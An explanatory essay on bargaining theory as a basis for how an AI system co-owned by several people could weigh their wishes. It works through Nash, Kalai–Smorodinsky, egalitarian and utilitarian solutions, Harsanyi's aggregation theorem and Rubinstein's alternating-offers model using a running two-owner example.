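# Normative bargaining solutions versus predicted bargaining outcomes as targets for AI alignment

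## What a bargaining problem is, and two questions to ask about it

Bargaining theory is the part of economics and game theory that deals with people who can gain by cooperating but disagree about how. A buyer and a seller may both profit from a sale at any of a range of prices, but they want different prices. An employer and a trade union are in the same position, as are two states drafting a trade treaty. The mathematician John Nash gave the theory its modern form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which reduced every such situation to the set of outcomes the parties could reach together and what each of them gets if they fail to agree. Economists call that pair a bargaining problem, and by a solution they mean a rule that picks one outcome from every bargaining problem.

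Bargaining theory bears on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act on the right wishes or principles, because one system may have to act for several people. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes a couple who buy a domestic robot and give it conflicting commands, and two nations that are considering deploying an extremely powerful AI system together. Whatever such a system does, it will give each party's wishes some degree of priority. Its designers can either state the rule that sets these priorities or leave them to chance.

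At present, which user an AI model favours is roughly a matter of accident. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that the usual chat format has a single user role and that the usual training reduces preferences to a single score. A model with no explicit rule for arbitration may therefore side with whoever words a request most assertively. They tested 26 language models on office tasks with several users. In one task, a chief executive orders a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it. Leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted. These tasks were easier than many real conflicts because an authority ranking settled who should prevail. Spouses, business partners and allied nations have no such ranking, and Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining preferences to later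 work.

### Utility

A rule for combining wishes needs a measure of them. Bargaining theory uses utility as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). It is a number that represents a person's preferences, including preferences among lotteries, not an amount of pleasure. Nash gives the example of a Mr Smith who may expect a Buick tomorrow, or a Cadillac, or a coin toss between the two. Suppose that Mr Smith can rank all such prospects and that his ranking never runs in a circle. Suppose also that for any prospect ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good to him, and that replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good one leaves him indifferent. Then each prospect can be assigned a utility so that the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

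We can measure a person's utilities by setting her worst outcome at 0 and her best at 100, then comparing each outcome in between with gambles between those two. If she is indifferent between getting an outcome for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, that outcome's utility is 70.

The choice of 0 and 100 was arbitrary. As Nash notes, if u is a utility function for someone, then so is au + b, for any positive a and any b. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes, and neither is more correct. Rescaling utilities in this way preserves the ratios between differences. A step from 20 to 60 counts for twice as much as a step from 60 to 80, measured by the risks the person would take for it, and this ratio is the same on every permitted scale.

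The zero and unit of each person's utility scale are arbitrary, so the construction gives no way to compare one person's numbers with another's. If one party gains eight units and the other gains two, it does not follow that the first gains more. Some bargaining rules don't need this comparison, but anyone applying a rule that does must get it from another source.

Bargaining theory assumes that people have utility functions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people may hold values they cannot trade off against one another, and that people construct their preferences from reasons and values as they go. The doubt seems fair to me, and it applies to every theory that starts from preferences. Conclusions from bargaining theory can be no firmer than this assumption.

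### The feasible set and the disagreement point

Setting up a bargaining problem means listing every agreement open to the parties, including agreements to draw lots, and the utility each agreement gives each party. These combinations of utilities form the feasible set. In an example from Kıbrıs (2008), *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a couple cannot decide between the park and the cinema. They can toss a coin, and each of them values the toss at the average of the two outings. Because such lotteries are allowed, every point on the straight line between two feasible points is also feasible, which makes the set convex. An AI system can also use a lottery, as in Critch's model, where it draws a random number at the start to select a policy (a plan of action for every situation) and then follows that policy permanently.

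The parties' beliefs also shape the set. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, imagine two people whose robot will divide a cake. Half the cake is worth 20 to each of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. One is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, the other that it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Parties who disagree about the facts can therefore both expect to gain by betting with each other.

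The disagreement point is the combination of utilities that the parties get without an agreement. In Kıbrıs's main example, a country negotiating to join the European Union bargains over the tariff on its imports from the Union. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country remains outside. Kıbrıs stresses that any one party can bring about disagreement alone, whereas an agreement needs everyone's consent. For jointly owned AI, Critch describes a disagreement in which each party gets its own system and the systems compete. Between states, that could mean an arms race. Nash sets each person's utility to zero at the disagreement point, so that utilities measure gains from agreement. The unit of each person's utility remains arbitrary.

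An outcome is Pareto efficient when no feasible alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. A weaker version requires only that no feasible alternative make everyone better off, and the difference matters in the example that follows.

### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben co-own an AI system that can work twelve hours a day. Each hour it spends on Ana's tasks is worth one unit on her utility scale. Each hour on Ben's tasks is worth half a unit on his, up to eight hours, after which he has no more work for it. The system runs only with both owners' consent, so without an agreement it stands idle. They agree about the facts and have nothing to bet on. With u_A for Ana's utility and u_B for Ben's, the feasible set contains every pair that satisfies

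u_A + 2u_B ≤ 12, u_B ≤ 4, u_A ≥ 0, u_B ≥ 0,

and the disagreement point is (0, 0).

Ana's utility is on the horizontal axis and Ben's is on the vertical axis. The frontier, the outer edge of the set, runs flat from (0, 4) to (4, 4) and then slopes down to (12, 0). Along the flat stretch, Ben has all the hours he can use, and only Ana's share of the other four varies. The point (2, 4) passes the weaker test because no alternative makes both of them better off. But it is not Pareto efficient, because it wastes two hours that Ana could have had without making Ben worse off. The corner (4, 4) is the only Pareto efficient point on the flat stretch. On the slope, every hour is used, and each additional unit of utility for Ben takes two hours from Ana, which lowers her utility by two units.

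Efficiency therefore narrows the choice to the line from (4, 4), where Ben does best, to (12, 0), where Ana does best. Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto-efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the people's utilities, but in this example the weights are little help in finding a compromise. The sum is highest at (4, 4) if a unit of utility for Ben counts for more than twice a unit for Ana, and at (12, 0) if it counts for less than twice. At exactly twice, every point on the line gives the same sum.

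The two numbers at the corner (4, 4) are equal only because of how Ana's and Ben's utilities are scaled. If Ben counted one unit per hour instead of half a unit, the same division of the day would be (4, 8), and the constraints would be u_A + u_B ≤ 12 and u_B ≤ 8. His preferences and the available hours would not change. Calling (4, 4) an equal gain therefore requires showing that one of Ana's units is worth the same as one of Ben's.

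The inequalities leave out many details, such as whether Ben's tasks are medical research or holiday planning, and which owner paid more for the system. Kıbrıs notes that two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point count as the same problem and get the same solution, however else they differ, and that critics have objected to this.

### What they would agree to, and what to choose for them

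One can ask what Ana and Ben would agree to if they negotiated. The answer may depend on things the inequalities leave out, such as who is in more of a hurry, who makes the first offer, and whether Ben hates arguing. They may also fail to agree. One can also ask what a neutral third party should choose for them. Answering that requires standards, such as efficiency or equal treatment, and reasons for holding them. The two answers can differ. An observer might learn that pairs like Ana and Ben usually settle at (10, 1) and still think this treats Ben badly.

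Economists have used the same formulas to prescribe bargaining outcomes and to predict them. Nash (1950) defined a solution as "the amount of satisfaction each individual should expect to get", and a few pages later described the solution point as representing what the two negotiators might agree upon as "fair bargains". His assumptions lean towards prediction, since they describe the negotiators as highly rational, equal in bargaining skill, and fully informed about each other's tastes. A companion paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derives his solution in two ways, from general properties that a solution should have and from a model of the negotiation.

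Kıbrıs describes two ways to read a bargaining rule. On the predictive reading, which he attributes to Nash, the rule describes the outcome of the parties' interaction, and economists should judge it by how well it fits real negotiations. On the normative reading, the rule is a prescription, much like an arbitrator's, and economists should judge it by whether it helps negotiators reach desirable agreements.

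The axioms, the separate requirements from which economists derive a rule, can also be read as either predictions or standards. As a prediction, Pareto efficiency means that rational negotiators will not stop while both can still gain. As a standard, it means that an arbitrator should not choose an outcome if another would make someone better off and no one worse off. Symmetry requires that parties in mirror-image positions get equal utilities. Nash justifies it as an expression of equal bargaining skill, while an arbitrator would justify it as an expression of impartiality. If Ana turns out to be a much better negotiator than the other party, Nash's justification fails but the arbitrator's still holds.

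Not everyone accepts that the axioms can serve both purposes. In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti lists several standard textbooks that present Nash's axioms as properties of a fair arbitrator's choices. He also quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who held in 1992 that this misunderstands Nash's motives and that other systems of axioms do make sense as schemes of fair arbitration. Mariotti agrees with Binmore about the axioms but uses a different axiom to defend Nash's solution as fair. Because the same formula can be justified in different ways, a reader who sees only the formula cannot tell which justification its user has in mind.

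The two readings also appear together in recent AI research. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), a paper on automated negotiation, presents Nash's solution as a "precise normative benchmark" and adds that rational players who take turns making offers converge on it. Whether the solution is fair and whether people reach it are separate questions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

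The builder of an AI system has to resolve this ambiguity because it affects the alignment target, the standard on which the system acts. Suppose a good forecast says that Ana and Ben would settle at (10, 1) because Ben gives way under pressure. A system built to carry out the predicted bargain would work two hours a day for Ben. A system built on a specified rule would start from the feasible set and the disagreement point, so Ben's weakness as a negotiator would not affect the result. The predictive system needs an accurate model of how the two behave, while the rule-based system needs their utilities and someone to choose and defend the rule.

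A third possibility is idealised agreement, which is what the parties would agree to under stated conditions better than the real ones. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a language model to simulate such a negotiation among rational stakeholders seeking mutual benefit, with everyone present, even those who are elsewhere in the story. This target is phrased as a prediction, but someone has to choose the conditions, and the reasons for choosing them are normative. Nash also idealised his bargainers by assuming that they are fully informed and equally skilled, which few real negotiators are.

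## What the main normative solutions require

Efficiency narrows Ana and Ben's choice to the line from (4, 4) to (12, 0). Picking one point on that line requires further standards. Economists disagree about which to use, and the four best-known rules each give a different point.

### Four rules, four answers

Let S be the feasible set, d the disagreement point and x an outcome in S. Ana's gain from x is x_A − d_A, and Ben's is x_B − d_B. Both get zero without an agreement, so in this example their gains equal their utilities.

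The Nash solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the gains,

(x_A − d_A)(x_B − d_B),

among the outcomes that leave neither party worse off than disagreement. On the sloping part of the frontier u_A = 12 − 2u_B, so the product is (12 − 2u_B)u_B. It peaks at 18 when u_B = 3, which gives (6, 3), or six hours of work for each owner. At that point, raising Ben's gain by 1 per cent would cost Ana 1 per cent of hers. Any further up the slope, Ana would lose a larger percentage than Ben would gain.

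Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, put forward a rule that also depends on the most each party could hope for. Let a_A be the highest utility Ana could get from any agreement that leaves Ben no worse off than disagreement, and define a_B in the same way for Ben. Their solution is the highest point at which

(x_A − d_A) / (a_A − d_A) = (x_B − d_B) / (a_B − d_B).

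Ana could get at most 12 and Ben at most 4, so Ana's gain must be three times Ben's. The highest point with that ratio is (7.2, 2.4), where each gets 60 per cent of their own maximum.

Ehud Kalai introduced the egalitarian solution in 1977. It is the highest point at which x_A − d_A = x_B − d_B. For Ana and Ben that is the corner (4, 4).

The utilitarian solution maximises the sum x_A + x_B. An hour is worth one unit to Ana and half a unit to Ben, so Ana gets the whole day and the outcome is (12, 0). The formula does not include the disagreement point, so, as Kıbrıs notes, the rule can leave someone worse off than with no agreement. For example, if Ben could get one unit on his own, the rule would still choose (12, 0). Limiting the choice to outcomes that both parties like at least as much as disagreement would fix this, and the rule would then choose (10, 1).

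| Solution | What it does | Outcome (u_A, u_B) | Hours for Ana | Hours for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | maximises the product of gains | (6, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | equalises shares of the largest possible gain | (7.2, 2.4) | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Egalitarian | equalises gains | (4, 4) | 4 | 8 |
| Utilitarian | maximises the sum | (12, 0) | 12 | 0 |

### Nash's axioms and his proof

Nothing about Ana and Ben suggests multiplying their gains. Nash reached the product indirectly, by listing axioms and proving that only one rule satisfies them all. Write F(S, d) for the outcome that a rule chooses, and F_A and F_B for what it gives each party. In the form that Kıbrıs uses, the axioms are these:

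1. Pareto efficiency: if some y in S gives one party more than x does and the other party no less, then F(S, d) is not x.
2. Symmetry: if d_A = d_B, and S contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b), then F_A(S, d) = F_B(S, d).
3. Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero of someone's utility scale changes the numbers but not the agreement. If λ replaces u_A by αu_A + β and u_B by γu_B + δ, with α and γ positive, then F(λ(S), λ(d)) = λ(F(S, d)).
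4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if T is a part of S that contains both d and F(S, d), then F(T, d) = F(S, d). Taking away outcomes that the rule did not choose makes no difference.

The reason for scale invariance is that units of utility are arbitrary, so an agreement should not depend on them unless someone has given them a meaning.

A rule that satisfies all four axioms must choose (6, 3) for Ana and Ben. Without the cap on Ben's work, he could use all twelve hours, and the feasible set would be the triangle u_A + 2u_B ≤ 12. If we double Ben's units by writing v_B = 2u_B, the triangle becomes u_A + v_B ≤ 12, which is symmetric between Ana and Ben. Symmetry then requires equal utilities and efficiency requires a point on the outer edge, so the rule must choose the midpoint, (6, 6). By scale invariance, it must choose (6, 3) in the original units. Restoring the cap u_B ≤ 4 cuts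 off the top of the triangle but leaves (6, 3) available, so independence requires the rule to choose it again.

Nash showed that his axioms select the point with the largest product of utility gains in every bargaining problem, although none of them refers to a product. Utilities can be rescaled so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that point and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore lies within a larger symmetric set bounded by the line u_A + u_B = 2. Symmetry and efficiency pick (1, 1) from the larger set, and independence implies that it is also the solution for the original set.

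The product rule itself satisfies the axioms. Doubling Ben's units doubles every product, so the same outcome still has the largest one. Removing outcomes with smaller products doesn't change which outcome is chosen either.

Without symmetry, the remaining axioms allow a family of weighted Nash solutions, which maximise

(x_A − d_A)^p (x_B − d_B)^(1−p)

for some p between 0 and 1. With p = 2/3, Ana and Ben end up at (8, 2). Kıbrıs interprets the weights as bargaining power. An arbitrator could instead use them to recognise a claim that the feasible set leaves out, for example that Ana paid two thirds of the price.

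### Independence or monotonicity

Critics of Nash's solution mostly object to the last step of the proof. Without the cap, Ana could get at most 12 and Ben at most 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them half of that maximum, so it matches Nash's solution at (6, 3). The cap removes only outcomes that give Ben more than four units, which neither rule had chosen. With the cap, Nash's solution stays at (6, 3), but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (7.2, 2.4), and Ben loses more than an hour of work a day.

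Nash defended independence by arguing that if two rational people would settle on a certain bargain, they should also be willing to promise in advance to ignore some of the other bargains. The promise shrinks their feasible set but gives them no reason to choose a different bargain.

The argument is simpler for an arbitrator, because if (6, 3) is the fairest outcome in a large set, it is still the fairest in any smaller set that contains it. An arbitrator who follows Kalai and Smorodinsky must choose (6, 3) over (7.2, 2.4) when there is no cap and (7.2, 2.4) over (6, 3) when there is one, so she cannot be using a single ranking of outcomes by fairness. Independence also reduces what she has to know. Whether Ben runs out of work after eight hours or ten matters under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule but not under Nash's, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Ben a motive to overstate how much work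 he has.

On the opposing view, what a person can fairly expect depends partly on the best she could have done. With the cap in place, (6, 3) gives Ben three quarters of the most he could get and Ana only half, so she might reasonably complain that she is making the larger concession.

A second objection to Nash's solution is that it can leave one party worse off when the parties' opportunities improve. Suppose that an upgrade lets Ben reuse some of the work the system does for Ana, so that each hour beyond her fourth also gives him a quarter of a unit. His total still cannot exceed 4. The frontier now slopes from (4, 4) to (12, 2) instead of (12, 0). Every outcome that was feasible before is still feasible, and neither party's maximum has changed. On the new slope u_B = 5 − u_A/4, and the product of the gains is largest at (10, 2.5). Under Nash's rule, the upgrade therefore lowers Ben's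 utility from 3 to 2.5, even though it could have benefited them both, so he has a reason to veto it if he can.

Kalai and Smorodinsky therefore replaced independence with an axiom of individual monotonicity. Suppose that S lies inside T, that the disagreement point is the same in both, and that the other party's maximum is also the same. Then party i must get at least as much in T as in S:

F_i(S, d) ≤ F_i(T, d).

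After the upgrade, their solution moves from (7.2, 2.4) to about (8.6, 2.9), and both owners gain.

For two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies this axiom together with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. The proof works in the opposite direction from Nash's, starting with a small set and enlarging it. Dividing Ana's utilities by 12 and Ben's by 4 gives each a maximum of 1 and makes their solution (0.6, 0.6). The four-sided figure with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so by symmetry and efficiency its solution must be (0.6, 0.6). Ana and Ben's full feasible set contains this figure and has the same maxima, so by monotonicity each of them must get at least 0.6 in the full set. No other feasible point gives both of them that much.

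The axiom protects a party only while the other party's maximum stays the same. Suppose Ben finds more work for the system and the cap disappears. The feasible set grows, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (7.2, 2.4) back to (6, 3). This time Ana loses from the expansion, so she would want to stop Ben from finding new uses for the system.

Among rules that are efficient, symmetric and scale invariant, only the Nash solution satisfies independence and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies individual monotonicity, so no rule satisfies all five axioms. One response is to ask how far a rule satisfies an axiom, rather than whether it does so fully. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* does this with an axiom that requires a solution to be at least as independent as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

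Another option is to give up scale invariance, as the egalitarian solution does. It satisfies independence and a stronger form of monotonicity, under which no one ever loses when the feasible set grows. It stays at (4, 4) under both the cap and the upgrade. Kıbrıs derives a theorem from Kalai's work that, for two parties, the egalitarian solution is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry, the weaker version of efficiency, and invariance to changes in the zeros of the utility scales.

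Because the egalitarian solution satisfies only the weaker version of efficiency, it can waste resources. Suppose Ben had only six hours of work for the system, so he could get at most 3. The egalitarian solution would be (3, 3), and the system would stand idle for three hours that Ana could have used without making Ben worse off.

Kıbrıs remarks that an axiom need not be desirable in every application. Independence seems the better standard for a single dispute over a fixed set of options, because the arbitrator doesn't have to judge the most each party could hypothetically get. Monotonicity matters more for an AI system that its owners expect to upgrade repeatedly, because under Nash's rule each upgrade could leave one of the owners worse off than before.

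### Comparing utilities between people

If Ben's scale counts one unit per hour instead of half a unit, the Nash solution becomes (6, 6) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution becomes (7.2, 4.8). Both still divide the day as before.

The egalitarian solution also becomes (6, 6), so Ben's share of the day drops from eight hours to six. The sum of utilities is now 12 everywhere on the slope, so the utilitarian rule ranks all divisions on it equally. If Ben's numbers were slightly more than doubled, the utilitarian rule would give him eight hours instead of none. Using either rule therefore requires a reason to treat a unit on Ana's scale as equal to a unit on Ben's, or to some other fixed fraction of it.

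Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, identifies two views of utility in bargaining theory. In the first, which underlies the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, utilities are numbers with no meaning beyond the preferences they represent. In the second, which underlies the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, utilities are amounts of something, such as willingness to pay.

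An example from Nash's paper illustrates the first view. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the scales Nash gives them, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, but it goes to Jack because if Bill kept it, their gains would be 14 and 4, and the product of the gains would fall from 60 to 56. Bill's larger number doesn't imply that he did better than Jack, since multiplying all of Jack's numbers by ten would lead to the same trade.

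Nash's solution derives a rate of exchange between the two scales from the bargaining problem. For Ana and Ben, the rate is two of Ana's units for one of Ben's. At that rate, (6, 3) gives them equal gains, and no feasible outcome has a larger sum. The proof of Nash's theorem shows that such a rate exists in every two-party problem. The rate depends on what the parties can trade off against each other, so it would change if the system became faster at Ben's tasks, and it does not measure how much an hour matters to either of them.

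A real comparison of two people's utilities needs outside information. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Harsanyi (2008) distinguishes comparisons of levels, such as whether Ana is better off than Ben, from comparisons of differences, such as whether an extra hour would benefit Ana more than Ben. Adding up utilities requires only comparisons of differences, and so does the egalitarian solution, because it equalizes gains over the disagreement point. Gains of (4, 4) can therefore count as equal even if Ana is rich and Ben is poor. John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off, when applied to utility, requires comparisons of levels.

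Harsanyi's method of comparison is a disciplined form of putting oneself in someone else's place. He supposes that a single function V gives the utility of any person in any position:

U_i = V(A_i, R_i),

where A_i lists the resources available to person i and R_i lists the traits that explain her tastes, including the effects of her genes, education and experience. If the laws of psychology are the same for everyone, V is the same for everyone, and its values are comparable. Nobody knows what V is, so people work with rough estimates. Harsanyi expects the estimates to be worst for people from very different cultures. He also describes a hard case, in which admirers of an esoteric kind of abstract art claim to enjoy it greatly and an outsider cannot tell whether they are deceiving themselves. He thought such cases rare in moral and political decisions. They would be less rare for an AI system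 with stakeholders all over the world.

Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends comparisons between people, using Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If the smallest improvement a person can notice counts the same for everyone, it can serve as the common unit. But this unit measures feelings, whereas the utilities in a bargaining problem represent preferences, and Ben may care about results he won't live to enjoy.

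Money is a more practical unit but a less neutral one. If Ben would pay 15 euros for an hour of the system's time and Ana would pay 10, the sum of their benefits in euros is highest when Ben gets his eight hours, but he may be willing to pay more only because he has more money.

Designers might also fix the units by convention. One common method rescales each person's utility so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1, then adds the rescaled utilities. For Ana and Ben, the sum is u_A/12 + u_B/4, which is highest at (4, 4). Without the cap it would be u_A/12 + u_B/6, which is the same at every efficient point. Under this convention Ben benefits from having less work for the system, because each of his hours counts for more. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses the same two maxima but gives him less when he has less work.

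In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) raises a different objection to such conventions, which is that maximizing a sum of rescaled utilities can leave a party worse off than it would be without any compromise. If Ana could get 5 on her own, she would have no reason to accept (4, 4). Treutlein therefore prefers to choose the compromise with a bargaining solution. The paper is about cooperation among agents in distant parts of the universe who cannot communicate, but the objection applies generally.

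### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took for granted that a group should add up its members' utilities, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Harsanyi argued for this in 1955 with what is now called his aggregation theorem. The theorem concerns how to rank all lotteries over outcomes from the group's point of view, and does not start from a single feasible set.

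Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states three premises:

- Each person's ranking of the lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility, roughly the conditions that the Mr Smith of Nash's example had to meet.
- The overall ranking satisfies the same axioms.
- If every person finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, then p is at least as good overall. If, in addition, someone finds p better, then p is better overall.

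It follows that the overall ranking orders lotteries by the expected value of a weighted sum of individual utilities. For Ana and Ben, the sum is

W = w_A u_A + w_B u_B,

with positive weights w_A and w_B.

A coin toss shows why the premises lead to a sum. Suppose heads gives (12, 0) and tails gives (4, 4). Ana's expected utility is then 8 and Ben's is 2, so both are indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed (8, 2). By the third premise, the toss and the guaranteed outcome are equally good overall. By the second, the toss's overall value is the average of W at (12, 0) and W at (4, 4), so W at (8, 2) must equal that average. The same reasoning applies to every pair of outcomes and every probability, so W must be linear in u_A and u_B.

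Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, and the best outcome for Ana and Ben depends on them. Choosing the weights still requires comparing their utilities. Critch and Russell's result is that every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum, but the weights may differ from one problem to the next. Harsanyi's theorem goes further because its premises require the same weights in every choice the group faces.

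Ranking lotteries by the Nash product violates the second premise. Suppose an indivisible prize is worth one unit of utility to whichever of two people receives it. Giving it to one of them yields utilities of (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the product is zero either way. A fair coin toss gives each person an expected utility of one half, so the product is one quarter. The toss therefore ranks above both of its possible outcomes, but on Harsanyi's premises a lottery can never be better than its best outcome.

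Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967 for this kind of reason. A coin toss gives both people a chance, and it seems fairer than handing the prize to one of them. If a fair chance has value of its own, as Diamond thought, the premise should be rejected, and Harsanyi's argument for sums then fails. But someone who thinks only final results matter has a strong reason to prefer a weighted sum to Nash's product.

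The third premise is open to doubt when people disagree about facts. In Critch and Russell's cake example, both people prefer the bet to an even split. The premise requires the group to prefer the bet too, although at least one of the two people is badly mistaken. Greaves reports the view of Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that a group should defer to its members' tastes but not to their beliefs about the world. On that view, the premise is safe only for lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts.

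Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that the theorem uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whereas utilitarianism is about well-being. These utilities depend on what risks people would take, and Harsanyi did not prove that they measure how well people's lives go. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to supply one. The objection has less force for an AI system meant to serve its stakeholders' preferences, because its designers need not claim that the sum of utilities measures well-being.

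### More than two parties

All four formulas extend to any number of people, and so does Nash's proof. With n people, the line u_A + u_B = 2 becomes u_1 + ... + u_n = n, and the rest of the argument is the same. Harsanyi's theorem also holds for any finite group, with one weight for each member.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, however, can be wasteful. Suppose a third owner, Carla, can get up to 10 units from a separate processor that Ana and Ben have no use for. Ana and Ben still cannot both get more than 60 per cent of their maxima, so the rule limits Carla to 60 per cent as well. The outcome is (7.2, 2.4, 6), although Carla could have 10 without reducing what Ana or Ben gets. The egalitarian solution wastes more, because it gives her only 4. Nash's solution is (6, 3, 10).

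A natural fix is to keep raising the shares of those who can still gain after the others have reached their limit. *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (Driesen, 2015) extends an axiomatic account of weighted Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions to many parties. The result needs a new consistency axiom. Consistency generally means that if some parties take their shares and leave, reapplying the rule to the rest should not change what they get.

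The Nash solution depends on who counts as a separate party. Suppose Ana's partner joins the agreement and wants exactly what Ana wants. The product now contains Ana's gain twice, u_A × u_A × u_B, and the solution moves from (6, 3) to (8, 2). This is the weighted Nash solution with a weight of two thirds on Ana's side. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions do not move, because adding a person with the same gains and the same maximum leaves each rule's condition unchanged. Maximizing the sum of gains also gives more weight to a side with more people, though in this example Ana already has the whole day. The rules therefore differ on whether two people with the same wishes should count for more than one, which is a moral question.

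Larger groups can also split, because some members may be able to make a separate deal. Suppose three laboratories can together produce 12 units of benefit, which they may divide as they like, and each gets nothing on its own. Nash's solution gives them 4 each. If two of them could produce 11 units without the third, they could leave and take 5.5 each.

Treutlein proves that the Nash solution can be unstable in this way, and for some groups no stable division exists. If every pair of the three laboratories could produce 11 units, each pair would need at least 11 to stay. The three pairs would then need at least 33 in total. That sum counts each laboratory twice, so the laboratories together would need at least 16.5 units, but there are only 12 to divide.

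## What real bargaining produces

Each of the four rules selects an outcome for Ana and Ben using only the feasible set and the disagreement point. A forecast of what they will actually agree to must also account for how they negotiate. Economists long doubted that any theory could provide such a forecast. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought the outcome would depend on psychological traits outside their theory, and others attributed it to "bargaining ability". Nash assumed such traits away. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein modelled the negotiation itself, offer by offer.

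### Taking turns

In Rubinstein's game, two players, Ana and Ben, bargain over how to divide a surplus of size 1. Ana proposes a split. If Ben refuses it, he makes a counter-offer one period later, which Ana can accept or refuse, and they can keep alternating offers forever until one is accepted. Earlier offers don't bind either player. The players lose value only through delay. A share received one period late is worth δ times as much, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, compare the procedure to haggling in a bazaar.

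Ana could announce that she will refuse anything below 90 per cent. If Ben believed her, he would do best to accept the remaining 10. A similar threat could support any other split, so requiring each player's plan to be a best reply to the other's does not single out one split. Rubinstein used a stricter standard, Reinhard Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium, under which each plan must remain a best reply at every point the game could reach. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

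Suppose that whoever proposes can expect to keep x. If Ben refuses Ana's offer, he becomes the proposer and gets x one period later, which is worth δx to him now. He will therefore accept δx and refuse anything less. Ana has no reason to offer more, so she keeps 1 − δx. As proposer she is in the same position that Ben would be in a period later, so her share is also x:

x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ).

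At δ = 0.9, Ana gets 0.526 and Ben gets 0.474. Ben gains nothing by refusing, since the 0.526 he could get next period is worth 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474 to him now. They agree immediately, although the game allows unlimited rounds of bargaining.

This calculation assumed that every proposer expects the same share. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that no other equilibrium exists. Let M be the most that a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium and m the least. Refusing an offer is worth between δm and δM to the responder. He accepts anything above δM, so m is at least 1 − δM, and he refuses anything below δm, so M is at most 1 − δm. Together, these inequalities imply that M and m both equal 1/(1 + δ).

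If the players differ in patience, with discount factors δ_A and δ_B, and Ana proposes first, she gets

(1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A δ_B).

When δ_A = 0.9 and δ_B = 0.8, A's share is 0.714. The formula does not include need, merit or who paid for the system. Binmore and colleagues likewise say that in their own model, who gets what depends only on how patient each player is.

The prediction is precise, but it depends on details that an outside observer might easily get wrong. Suppose each round costs the players a fixed sum instead of a fraction of their share. If Ana and Ben are dividing a dollar, and a round costs Ana one cent and Ben two, Ana gets the whole dollar when she proposes first. If the costs are swapped, she gets one cent. With equal costs there are many equilibria, and in some of them the players refuse offers before they settle. If players with a common discount factor above 0.99 can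 divide the dollar only into whole cents, any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues doubt that this last problem is serious, because people seldom measure the value of small delays more finely than they measure money.

Later work has both strengthened and weakened the result. People often give extra weight to the immediate present instead of discounting at a constant rate, and Schweighofer‐Kodritsch (2018) proved in *Time Preferences and Bargaining* that even a weak bias of this kind is enough to make the equilibrium unique and efficient. But Busch and Wen (1995) showed in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* that many equilibria can exist when the players' payoffs during each period of disagreement depend on a further game between them, such as a union and an employer deciding every week whether to strike or lock out.

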